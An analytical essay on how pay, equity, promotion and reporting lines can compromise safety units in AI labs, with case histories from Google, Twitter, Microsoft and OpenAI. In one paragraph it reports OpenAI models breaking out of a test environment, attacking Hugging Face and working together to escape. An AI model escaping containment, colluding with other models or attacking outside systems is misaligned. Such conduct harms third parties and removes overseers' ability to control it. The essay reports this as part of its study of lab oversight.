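# Career incentives, staffing and capture of safety units in AI labs

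## How safety staff depend on the leaders they check

Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have safety units whose job includes finding, reporting or blocking risks in the lab's own models. A safety unit may conclude that a model needs stronger safeguards, that a release should wait or that a training run should stop. The executives who lead the lab usually decide whether to act on these conclusions, and they also set the unit's pay, staffing and budget.

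Any in-house checker faces some version of this problem, from a bank's internal auditors to an aircraft maker's safety engineers. When a checking body serves the interests or adopts the outlook of those it checks, this is usually called capture. Capture can happen without bribery or even bad faith, as when a reviewer sincerely comes to read doubtful test results the way the product team does.

### What safety units do

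Much safety work is research. Staff look for ways to make models follow human intentions, build tests for dangerous abilities, and study whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. Other staff deal with models already in use. OpenAI (2025) described platform safety teams that write usage policies, monitor how models behave, act against violations and pass what they learn back to earlier stages of development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, describes work that begins well before release, with sandboxes (sealed-off computer environments) that contain models during research, followed by alignment tests and close monitoring once employees use a model internally.

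Review before release is a different job, because the reviewer must give a verdict on a particular model that colleagues want to ship. Many labs have written policies for this. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, found capability thresholds in nine companies' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, at which a company promises stronger safeguards.

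At OpenAI, staff first run tests that stand in for the dangerous ability, then weigh other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out harmful behaviour. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the finding on whether a model has crossed a threshold also reflects "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can then approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Dependence on leadership can therefore affect both how people interpret test results and whether others act on that interpretation.

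OpenAI has proposed a stronger check for training runs. Its September 2026 guidelines, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, call for a structured, evidence-based argument about risk before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a member of another team must look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent report. A research head or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review it, and each of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting these rules into practice when it published them, and the head of safety still has a boss.

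An embedded evaluator works in the lab with access close to an employee's but belongs to an outside organisation, which pays their salary. In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

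Formal reviews cover only part of what safety staff decide. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) listed choices that OpenAI employees made along the way: which tests to run on a model with still-unknown abilities, whether and how closely to monitor it, how to respond when models were found to be working together to escape, and how soon to restart training after a partial fix. Staff make choices like these during everyday work, and the outcome depends heavily on how free they feel to stop that work.

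### Five ties to leadership

Safety staff depend on leaders most obviously for their pay. Managers who answer to leadership write the performance reviews that raises and bonuses depend on. A bonus is easier to reduce than a salary, because nobody has to explain why a bonus is smaller than last year's.

A safety employee's promotion depends on whom they report to. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI merged safety and research under a new vice president in July 2026, while its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving. According to a newsletter commentary, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss Who Does Not Report to Safety*, safety teams reported to the vice president, Mia Glaese, who reported to the chief research officer, Mark Chen. In a memo on the change, Chen acknowledged that the company was training models at a much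 faster pace and that release cycles had shortened. Under this reporting structure, a safety employee hoping for promotion needed the good opinion of people who were also responsible for research output.

Equity means shares, options or profit units in the employer, given as part of pay. It vests, or becomes the employee's own, on a schedule that often runs over several years. A reviewer who leaves or is dismissed normally forfeits any equity that has not yet vested. The reviewer keeps vested equity, but if the company is unlisted, there may be no buyer until it arranges a sale or lists its shares. If the company's value falls, both vested and unvested equity lose value.

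A safety employee's career depends on more than their current boss. An outside option is the best job a person could get if they left or were dismissed, and a good one makes dissent easier. But the market for safety specialists is small, and its employers know one another. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, describes their earlier careers. Tomek Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Jasmine Wang at the UK government's AI institute, and Mikita Balesni at Apollo Research, one of the outside evaluators. Their careers show how readily people move between labs, government and evaluators. An outside evaluator may therefore be assessing a future employer. People also carry their reputations between these jobs, which could help a principled objector as easily as hurt one. If a single lab became nearly the only buyer of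 these skills, a situation economists call monopsony, everyone's outside option would get worse.

Safety units as a whole depend on leadership, which allocates the staff and compute (time on the specialised chips that run AI models) that their research needs. In 2023, for example, OpenAI pledged a fifth of its computing power to one safety team, according to Tech Brew. Leadership also decides whether a unit exists. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), nobody disputed that senior staff in existing teams now held the work, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.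 Constantin complained, however, that no single team had a complete view any more. If that is right, a safety unit can become less effective even if all its members keep their salaries and shares.

### Capture without a threat

A reviewer can also drift towards leadership's view without anyone using pay or promotion to influence them. People who join a lab often already believe in its purpose. Korbak and his co-authors wrote, after their dismissal, that OpenAI's mission "has been central to our lives". Someone with that commitment may readily think that a delay would let a less careful rival take the lead, and leadership might give the same reason for pressing on.

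Friendship influences reviewers less visibly. Reviewers eat lunch with the engineers who would lose months of work if a release stopped. Those engineers are also their best source of information, because they know how they trained the model, which odd results they have already explained and which tests they consider unfair. A reviewer who quarrels with them may still get the files but lose the informal warnings. Staying close to them, however, means getting their interpretation along with the facts. This can happen even if none of the five ties grows stronger, so a remedy aimed only at money would not address it.

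### Two ideas from economics

Economists use the term "career concerns" for the way the prospect of future jobs and pay affects how people work now. Bengt Holmström set out the idea in 1982 in *Managerial Incentive Problems*. In his model, nobody knows a worker's ability at the start. Employers watch the worker's performance, which mixes ability, effort and luck, and set each new wage according to what they now believe about the worker's ability. No contract links pay to results, but good results now raise later wages, so the worker takes actions that employers cannot see to make current results look good. Employers expect this and allow for it, but the worker has to keep it up because anyone who stopped would look less able than they are. The incentive is strongest early in a career, when employers are least sure of the worker's ability. It can do good or harm, depending on how well the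 things that build a reputation match what the employer needs.

Safety staff are hard to judge by their results. When a reviewer blocks a release and no disaster follows, observers cannot tell whether it was a good call or a false alarm. They can see the delay and whether the reviewer was pleasant to deal with. Career concerns can also make reviewers too cautious, because approving a model that then does damage is a visible mistake. Whether reviewers feel pushed towards caution or approval depends on who judges them, and inside a lab that is usually someone with a launch date to meet.

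The multitask problem arises when people have several duties and their employer can measure only some of them. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) showed that rewarding the measurable duties leads people to put less effort into the others. In the paper's example, teachers paid by test scores have reason to neglect whatever the tests leave out. Raising the reward makes this worse. A flat wage can work better, and so can splitting the duties between different people. *Job Design and Incentives* (Balmaceda, 2011) likewise found that firms narrow jobs to stop workers from neglecting the poorly rewarded parts, but have less need to do so when moral standards motivate the workers.

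A lab can measure a launch by its date, user count and revenue, but harm avoided leaves no record. OpenAI's merger in July 2026 made one executive responsible for both research and safety, the kind of mixed job that Holmstrom and Milgrom would consider splitting. According to 卜, the September guidelines instead make the senior leaders of a training run directly accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and count this in performance reviews. The company therefore measures some safety work, but this doesn't cover harm that would have surfaced a year later in somebody else's hands. Leaders whose reviews suffer from incidents may also have a reason to recognise fewer of them.

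### A reviewer with $5 million in equity

A hypothetical example shows how these ties add up. A reviewer holds $2 million of unvested equity and $3 million of vested but unsold equity, and thinks blocking a release would carry a 10% chance of dismissal and would lower the share price by 5%.

Dismissal would cost the reviewer the unvested $2 million, so a 10% chance of it is an expected loss of $200,000. The fall in share price would cost another $250,000 across the whole $5 million. The total expected loss from one decision is therefore about $450,000. The exact figure is $440,000, because a dismissed reviewer no longer owns the unvested shares whose price has fallen. Two remedies reduce different parts of this loss. The cash rows below assume that the lab pays the same amounts in cash on the same schedule, so $2 million is still unpaid.

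| Arrangement | Expected loss from dismissal | Loss from share price |
|---|---|---|
| Equity, no job protection | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Equity, full job protection | $0 | $250,000 |
| Cash, no job protection | $200,000 | $0 |
| Cash, full job protection | $0 | $0 |

Even full protection from dismissal leaves more than half of the loss in place, and cash pay alone leaves the reviewer afraid of losing the job.

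The calculation leaves out lost salary and stalled promotion, which would raise the total, and a good outside option, which would lower it. The reviewer would also know that colleagues stood to lose money. If a thousand of them held similar stakes, the same 5% would cost them $250 million in total. Conscience, a professional reputation for honesty, and concern for their own and their families' safety push reviewers the other way. Someone certain that a release would kill people would probably not hesitate over $450,000. The money is more likely to matter when the evidence is ambiguous enough for two honest people to read it differently, which is also when a lab most needs the reviewer's judgement.

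Equity can also give a reviewer a reason to oppose a release, because a release that goes badly can sink the share price. If the reviewer sees a 10% chance of an accident that would halve the price, that risk lowers the expected share price by 5%, which cancels out a 5% expected gain from releasing the model.

### The argument for keeping safety staff close

That last calculation supports a serious defence of the ordinary arrangement. Shared equity can make staff care whether the company survives the next ten years, and it may not survive if it causes a catastrophe. The defence is weaker when the harm falls on outsiders, because such harm lowers the share price only to the extent that customers, courts or regulators make the company pay for it.

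Defenders also argue that a reviewer who loses $450,000 by blocking a release is more credible, because nobody can attribute the decision to self-interest. Colleagues may also accept a costly decision more readily from one of their own than from a protected outsider. One reply is that a well-run lab would act on the estimate of risk regardless of what it cost the reviewer. Real labs leave room for persuasion, so the credibility argument has some force. But the reviewer sends this signal only by blocking the release, not by quietly finding the evidence reassuring.

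Access is probably the strongest part of the defence. Employees see problems early, know whom to ask and can argue with executives directly. According to the letter, Balesni discussed limits on hard-to-monitor AI designs with board members and top executives while working at OpenAI. Employees can also win. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes one such episode, based on internal Slack messages. An outsider with a guaranteed salary and no friends at the company might have been unable to do either. But leadership grants this access and can withdraw it. Korbak and colleagues, who give only their own side of the dispute, wrote that their dismissal had left former coworkers afraid to speak and unsure which contacts with outside experts the company still allowed.

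## Responsible-AI teams at Google, Twitter and Microsoft, 2020–2023

Other companies had dismissed researchers in similar roles before OpenAI dismissed three in October 2026. Years before AI labs set up units for catastrophic risk, large technology companies had "responsible AI" teams, which mostly studied harms such as racial bias and misinformation. Few could block a release, and they depended on leadership much as today's safety units do. Between 2020 and 2023, Google dismissed both leaders of one team, Twitter laid off almost all of another, and Microsoft moved most of a third to other groups and then closed it.

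### Google

Margaret Mitchell, a specialist in software that describes images, set up Google's Ethical AI team in late 2017. Timnit Gebru, known for showing that facial-analysis software works badly on dark-skinned women, joined her as co-leader in September 2018. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes the team as about a dozen people who mainly did research. Mitchell and Gebru reported to Samy Bengio, a senior researcher in Google's most prominent AI lab, Google Brain, and came to see him as an ally.

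The team also changed some products. After one member had a quiet talk with an engineer, Gmail stopped suggesting replies that assumed an engineer was a man. The team helped persuade Google to offer only a narrow face-recognition service, for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose. Google gave up revenue by doing so, which shows that the team had influence. But the team had to rely on persuasion, and Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for safeguards herself because Google did not regularly provide engineers for such work.

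Google was wary of such research from early on. Mitchell's first paper there, on detecting smiles equally well across races and genders, took rounds of meetings with lawyers. She later complained to Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, that unfair performance reviews had branded her as uncollaborative and kept her from promotions and raises. Dean eventually let her change supervisors. Mitchell and Gebru both blamed much of their treatment on sexism in the company, and Gebru also blamed racism. But people whose job includes raising objections to their colleagues' work can also be seen as uncollaborative just for doing it.

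In September 2020, Gebru began a paper on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, with the linguist Emily Bender and several colleagues. According to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020), the draft covered four risks: the energy used in training, bias in datasets too large for anyone to check, research effort diverted from other approaches, and text convincing enough to mislead people. Google's search engine already used such a model. Leadership knew about the paper by October, when Dean told Gebru that he "would definitely learn from reading it", Simonite reported.

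Google had tightened its control of research that year with a "sensitive topics" procedure, which required researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before taking up certain subjects. Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) found at least three cases in which Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. One senior manager told authors to take great care over their tone but not to hide from real challenges, according to the same report as carried by Insurance Journal, *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020).

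In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. By Gebru's account, Kacholia said that a group of product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable. Bengio then had to read the objections aloud to Gebru from a document he was not allowed to send her. Gebru wrote a six-page reply, offering to remove her own name if Google told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, once she had time to prepare her team. She also emailed a list for women in Google Brain, accusing the company of silencing marginalised voices and urging colleagues to stop writing diversity documents. Kacholia rejected the terms and ended her employment at once, citing the email to the list as conduct unfit for a Google manager.

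Gebru said on December 2 that Google had fired her. Dean told staff in an email that Google had accepted her resignation. Platformer published his email alongside hers in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean also wrote that reviewers had received the paper a day before its deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored newer work on efficient models and on reducing bias. Gebru and Dean were describing the same exchange, in which Gebru offered to leave later if Google refused her terms and Google chose an immediate date.

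Dean's procedural complaint looks weak given Google's usual practice. Staff who collected review data found that 41% of approvals came after the deadline and most of the others just before it, Vice reported. Nearly 30 colleagues had assessed the paper, according to a staff letter quoted by VentureBeat (2020), and Bengio had approved it. Another Google researcher, Nicolas Le Roux, wrote in a public post reported by MIT Technology Review that reviewers had checked his papers for sensitive material but never for the quality of the literature review. The conference later accepted the disputed paper. Google may have had sound scientific objections, but authors normally address such objections by revising.

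Google fired Mitchell in February 2021. Sources inside the company told Simonite that she had run a script to collect notes from her work email about alleged discrimination. According to a company statement in TechCrunch (2021), Google locked her account in January after its security system detected that someone had copied thousands of files and shared them with outside accounts. Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021) reports that Google said it dismissed her for breaching its code of conduct and security policies, including by removing confidential documents and other employees' private data. Mitchell's lawyers said Google fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

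Google placed the team under Marian Croak, an engineering vice president who reported to Dean, the day before it dismissed Mitchell. Grant and Bass (2021), in *Google’s A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*, described this as an attempt to steady the groups after months of chaos, and noted that Kacholia would no longer oversee them. Croak took charge of ten teams, according to SouthGATV's *Google reshuffles AI team leadership after researcher’s controversial departure*. Fortune (2021) reported that Bengio lost part of his responsibilities and resigned in April. The team lost both its leaders and the manager who protected them within about four months.

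In a December letter quoted by Fortune (2020), the team's remaining members wrote that their research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests". In response to the complaints about discrimination, Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's exit, and Google began grading executives on workforce diversity, according to NDTV. But Simonite's source at Google said that future research projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Those product teams included people whose work the researchers might criticise.

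Croak promised in May 2021 to double the division to 200 people. Alex Hanna, who left the team in February 2022, said in Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team, Google is light* (2022) that this "definitely hasn't happened". Croak replied that the teams were still growing, but Google gave no figures. Tulsee Doshi, the division's head of product, argued that having a single leadership made it easier to spread tools across the company. More staff would not have made the division's ethics reviews mandatory. Doshi's colleague Blake Lemoine, an engineer who thought Google was heading in the right direction, said product groups did not have to ask for one, although YouTube and Safe Search often did.

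### Twitter

Twitter's team for machine learning ethics, transparency and accountability, known as META (unrelated to Facebook's owner), had more freedom to publish. Rumman Chowdhury joined the company in February 2021, when it bought her AI risk start-up, and led the team as an engineering director. The team studied Twitter's own algorithms, and in October 2021 Twitter published a finding that the timeline amplified right-wing politicians more than left-wing ones in six of the seven countries studied. Twitter also ran a contest that paid outsiders to look for bias in its photo-cropping software. The winning entry showed that the software favoured slim, young, light-skinned faces, and Twitter said it would stop cropping photos in previews.

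In November 2021, Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* pointed out that an executive could easily have argued against publishing any of this. The article praised Twitter's leaders for publishing it but warned that such teams were fragile and could disappear in a budget cut or reorganisation.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in late October 2022. Members of its responsible-AI team had expected him to cut the team and hurried to publish their studies before the sale closed, according to interviews that Business Insider summarised. About a week after the takeover, Twitter dismissed all but one member of the team. Musk publicly attributed the company's mass layoffs to losses that he put at more than $4 million a day.

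Fortune (2023) reported that the team was removed a few days before the mass layoffs, which would suggest that someone had singled it out. Chowdhury's own post does not fit that timing. Gizmodo reproduced the post, which is dated November 4, the day Twitter began the mass layoffs. In it, she wished readers a "happy layoff eve" beside a screenshot of her locked email account.

### Microsoft

Microsoft divided its responsible-AI work among several groups. Its Office of Responsible AI wrote principles and rules for the whole company, and the ethics and society team helped engineers and designers apply them. That team was part of the Cognition group, which built AI services, according to *Microsoft Cuts Ethics Squad*. In 2020 the team had about 30 people, including engineers, designers and philosophers. They created a role-playing game in which product designers imagined the harm a product might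 do, and later studied the risks of putting OpenAI's technology into Microsoft's products.

One of those products was Bing Image Creator, which made pictures from written prompts. In a 2022 memo, the team warned that a prompt giving only an artist's name and a medium, such as painting, produced images almost indistinguishable from the artist's own. The team proposed blocking the names of living artists and creating a marketplace that would show an artist's work when users searched for the artist's name. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* cites employees as saying that the company adopted neither idea before it launched the tool in several countries that October. Microsoft replied that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible-AI staff. Both accounts could be true if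 Microsoft made other changes.

In October 2022, Microsoft cut the team to about seven people in a reorganisation. John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, said in a recorded meeting that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, were putting "very very high" pressure on staff to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly, so most of the team would move elsewhere in the company. One employee asked him to reconsider because of the team's concerns about harm to society. Montgomery declined, saying that the pressures remained the same, but he assured staff that the team was evolving and would not disappear. On March 6, 2023, he called the remaining members to a meeting, where they learned that Microsoft was eliminating the team.

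The closure came during company-wide layoffs of 10,000 people. Microsoft told Meyer (2023, *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*) that over six years it had increased the number of people in product teams who made sure it followed its AI principles. It said it had also expanded the Office of Responsible AI, which reviewed sensitive uses across the company. By this account, Microsoft had only moved the work, and had more responsible-AI staff than before. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Meyer that this arrangement was probably not stable in the long term without a central team.

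### Reviews, promotion and personal risk

Most responsible-AI staff never had a public quarrel with their employer. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with 26 people at 19 organisations, most of them in the United States. Most of the interviews took place in late 2019, and they included direct questions about careers, such as how performance reviews treated responsible-AI work. Chowdhury co-wrote the paper before she joined Twitter.

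Eleven of the 26 did this work as volunteers, outside their official jobs. One interviewee said that many volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance evaluations. Some looked for bias in models already on their way to release, and in a few companies leadership created a full-time team only after seeing what the volunteers had found. Rakova and colleagues reported that these volunteers sometimes risked their career progress to do so. Holmstrom and Milgrom's multitask model would predict that most employees in this position would drop the unpaid work and concentrate on what their managers measured.

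Staff in official responsible-AI jobs still had difficulty persuading colleagues. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues conducted 25 interviews, mainly with current or former responsible-AI staff, and spent about 40 hours observing talks and other events. Four interviewees worked in machine learning without a responsible-AI role and were among the kind of people ethics staff had to persuade. One of them, a director at a large company, said he had never needed to consult its fairness team and that ethical problems rarely came up, although outside academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

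Ali and colleagues found that companies tended to judge employees by launches and a few metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. An engineer who delayed a launch to check for bias could therefore hurt their chance of promotion, and the ethics worker who asked for the delay needed that engineer's goodwill. Another interviewee, James, had interned at a company that measured success by user engagement. His job was to find proof that leaving the product alone would cost the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw such proof while he was there.

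Staff adapted to this by changing how they talked. Kate, who had worked at several companies, rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to product teams and instead told them she was there to help them make a better product. The Microsoft memo on Bing Image Creator similarly warned of damage to Microsoft's brand as well as harm to artists. Commercial arguments may get more done than moral ones, but they work poorly when a product is profitable and the harm falls on people who aren't customers. A team that makes only commercial arguments for years may also find it hard to remember the moral ones.

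Frequent reorganisations made persuasion even harder. James had three bosses during a three-month internship. An ethics worker who had spent a year winning a product manager's trust could suddenly lose that contact, even if nobody intended to weaken the ethics team.

Some interviewees described the personal risk. Dave, who had started the ethics programme at his previous company, left because he expected to be the one who found a problem near a launch and had to blow the whistle without protection. Sam said that loudly asking for more brakes on a product was risky because the company's process made no provision for it. Several people thought the danger was greater for staff from marginalised groups, and many mentioned Gebru, whose departure from Google had become a warning to people who had never worked there.

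Neither study measured promotion rates or compared ethics staff with similar colleagues elsewhere in the same company. Both groups of researchers found interviewees partly through personal referrals, and people with a grievance may have been more eager to talk. But fear could bias the results the other way. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people, and many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews are good evidence of how career pressure works, but not of how often it changes a decision.

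The most prominent people found other work. Gebru founded an independent research institute, which Hanna joined, and Bengio went to Apple. But Simonite reported that jobs outside the big companies were scarcer and paid much less, especially for people without a doctorate in computer science. The sociologists and anthropologists whom Gebru and Mitchell had fought to hire had more to lose by speaking out than their leaders.

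### Capture or ordinary management?

The fight over Gebru's paper is evidence that leadership had not captured the Ethical AI team, since a company has little reason to dismiss a critic who already shares its outlook. Capture becomes a concern afterwards, among the researchers who stay. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained that after Gebru's exit, company lawyers had changed a paper to play down the problems it reported and remove references to Google's own technology. Hanna described the later approval process as arduous and arbitrary. Researchers who expect such treatment may choose safer subjects, leaving the company no need to edit their papers.

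Google also had ordinary reasons to act. Gebru had set conditions for staying and told colleagues to stop work on company programmes, and some of them found her hard to work with. Mitchell's dismissal is weak evidence of capture, because many employers would dismiss someone for sending large numbers of internal files to outside accounts. Whether the law protects an employee who gathers evidence of discrimination this way is a separate question. Google's handling of the paper is stronger evidence of capture, because product leaders apparently helped to judge research that criticised a product, and Gebru could not learn their names.

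Twitter's layoffs look more like a cost cut than a reaction to the ethics team's findings. The company dismissed about half its workforce, and a team that brought in no revenue was easy to cut. The loss of nearly everyone on the team shows only that the new leadership thought the work dispensable, which Musk could have concluded without disputing any of the findings. Random cuts would have left a team of ten with one person or none only about 1% of the time, but companies cut whole teams. The old leadership had let the team publish freely but had given it no protection against new leadership.

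There is a reasonable case for Microsoft's decision to move staff into product teams. Ethics workers interviewed by Ali and colleagues said that their advice was most useful at the design stage, but that they often saw a product only after engineers had trained the model. Staff who work alongside the engineers can raise concerns earlier. The drawback is that they then report to a manager who has a launch date to meet and who writes their performance reviews. How much this matters depends on whether they can take a disagreement to someone outside the product group who has the power to stop a release.

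Microsoft's staff could still turn to the Office of Responsible AI, which was outside the product group, so the company had not removed every check. But Montgomery told the team that leadership wanted faster releases, not that the team would work better elsewhere. Executives had a lot of money in mind, as Microsoft had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would bring in $2 billion a year. Montgomery's recorded explanation is the best direct evidence in the three cases that commercial pressure weakened a responsible-AI team. The final layoff is harder to interpret. Microsoft was cutting only about one job in twenty, so closing the whole team was a more deliberate choice than it would have been at Twitter, but only about seven people were left by then.

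### After 2023

Other companies also broke up central teams. In November 2023 Meta split up its Responsible AI team and moved most of its members to the group that built generative AI products. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had worked on controlling AI smarter than people.

Google disputed a report of cuts in March 2023, telling Fortune that responsible AI remained a top priority and that it was still investing in these teams. In April 2024 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible-AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab, to bring them closer to the people building the models. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI was still publishing an annual report in 2025. Twitter, which had once published its algorithms' faults, was by then called X. In March 2025 it became part of Musk's AI company xAI, which built frontier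 models, and SpaceX bought xAI in 2026.

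## OpenAI's safety team and exit agreements, 2023–2024

Unlike the teams at Google, Twitter and Microsoft, safety staff at OpenAI worked under a board with a duty to put a public mission ahead of profit. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the business that sold ChatGPT. The mission was to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work as well as people, benefits everyone. In November 2023, the board used its power to dismiss the chief executive.

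### The staff letter of November 2023

On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it but giving no details. Ilya Sutskever, a board member and OpenAI's chief scientist, voted for the dismissal and gave Altman the news. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and three senior researchers resigned in solidarity with Altman. Altman spent the weekend trying to negotiate his return. When that failed, Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, announced it had hired him and Brockman to run a new research group.

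By Monday, OpenAI employees were signing a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. More than 500 of about 700 had signed when *The OpenAI saga is far from over* (Shontell, 2023) reported that a venture capital firm had apparently helped draft it. Fortune (2023) reported the same day that more than 700 of 770 had signed. Sutskever signed too, three days after helping to remove Altman. Altman returned within five days of his dismissal, and Sutskever and several others who had voted against him left the board.

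A lot of money depended on the outcome. Much of the staff's pay came as profit participation units, a form of equity that they could sell only in tender offers arranged by the company. Thrive Capital, an investment firm, was leading one such offer, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was due to close at the start of December. No money had changed hands yet, and Shontell judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. An employee with $3 million of vested units could have hoped to sell some of them within weeks, but now had to consider that they might end up worthless.

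People still dispute how much employees' financial stakes influenced their support for Altman. In May 2025, OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that there was "zero support" for the claim that employees had backed him solely because of those stakes. A former employee who had signed the letter called this "a blatant lie" and recalled many conversations about how the crisis would affect the tender offer. But the same person said that many colleagues who did not really trust Altman had signed because they thought the company would otherwise die. Their motives were partly financial and partly a wish to save work they believed in, and they may not have been able to separate the two.

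There is also good evidence of loyalty. Keach Hagey, a reporter interviewed in the podcast *Artificial* (2024), mentioned the tender offer only after saying that employees found Altman inspiring, enjoyed the work and thought they were building one of the most important products in the history of technology. Brockman and the three researchers put their equity at risk by resigning before Microsoft offered anyone a job. The board's refusal to explain itself also gave employees a reason to object that was unrelated to money or Altman.

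The threat to move to Microsoft may have been partly a bluff. According to Wccftech, a technology news site, Microsoft had promised only verbally to match employees' pay, and one employee doubted that it would make up for their lost equity. Another said that nobody wanted to work at Microsoft. But Salesforce's chief executive had also publicly offered to match the cash and equity of any OpenAI researcher who resigned. With offers like these, employees could credibly threaten to leave even if they didn't want to.

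Some employees also felt pressure to sign. Anyone who held out would be easy to identify if Altman returned, and each new signature made it more likely that those who stayed would own units in an empty company. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence of enthusiasm. It would be more informative to compare employees who had a lot to sell with those who had joined too recently to sell anything, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. Money may not have been most signers' main motive, but they stood to lose money by waiting. Someone with no stake in the sale could have spent a week pressing the board for its reasons before choosing a side.

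The board's independent directors had no equity in OpenAI to influence their judgement. They still lost the dispute over Sam Altman's dismissal, because OpenAI could not function without its staff, and much of the staff's wealth depended on him. Microsoft wanted OpenAI's governance changed so that such an upheaval could never happen again, according to people cited in the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. After November 2023, safety staff could still appeal to a board, but its members knew what had happened to the last directors who overruled leadership.

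### The Superalignment team

Sutskever never returned to work after the crisis but did not formally leave OpenAI until May 2024. His absence weakened the Superalignment team, which he had led with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. OpenAI had created the team in July 2023 to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) said the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to this effort.

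*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never got anything close to the promised 20%, according to all six people familiar with its work who spoke to Kahn. The team received chips through the company's ordinary compute budget, which leadership reassessed every quarter. Between budget meetings, researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute for new projects, but leadership routinely rejected the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. The team still published some research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

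The New Yorker published more precise figures in an April 2026 investigation, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes at length. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it reserved better hardware for work that made money.

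Most of these sources probably sympathised with the team, and every research group in an AI lab wants more chips. But sources gave two publications much the same account two years apart, and OpenAI, which has the usage records, does not appear to have published figures that contradict it.

Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's access to compute got worse after the board crisis, while one said that the team had been short of it from the start, in summer 2023. A shortage that began after the crisis might have been retaliation for Sutskever's vote against Altman, whereas an earlier one looks more like ordinary competition for scarce chips. Several sources explained the decline differently, saying that Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win arguments over compute.

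Leike resigned in May 2024, within days of Sutskever's formal departure. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with leadership about the company's core priorities for some time and thought it should put much more effort into preparing for the next generations of models. He added that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

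Altman and Brockman replied that they were grateful to Leike and that safety work had to keep improving with each new model. They favoured close testing of models under development over theories about how to make much more powerful ones safe. This view is defensible and would justify moving safety staff closer to the engineers building current models, but it does not explain why leadership promised the compute and then refused requests for it while the team still existed.

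Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, estimated in Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had once focused on long-term risks had left by August 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company set up a seven-person mission alignment team that September and later disbanded it as well.

### What a separate budget needs

A safety unit's budget is separate if leadership cannot cut it to win an argument or make room for a product. OpenAI publicly promised resources to the Superalignment team but allocated them through its ordinary quarterly process. To give the team a separate budget, OpenAI would at least have had to commit a specific amount over a specific period.

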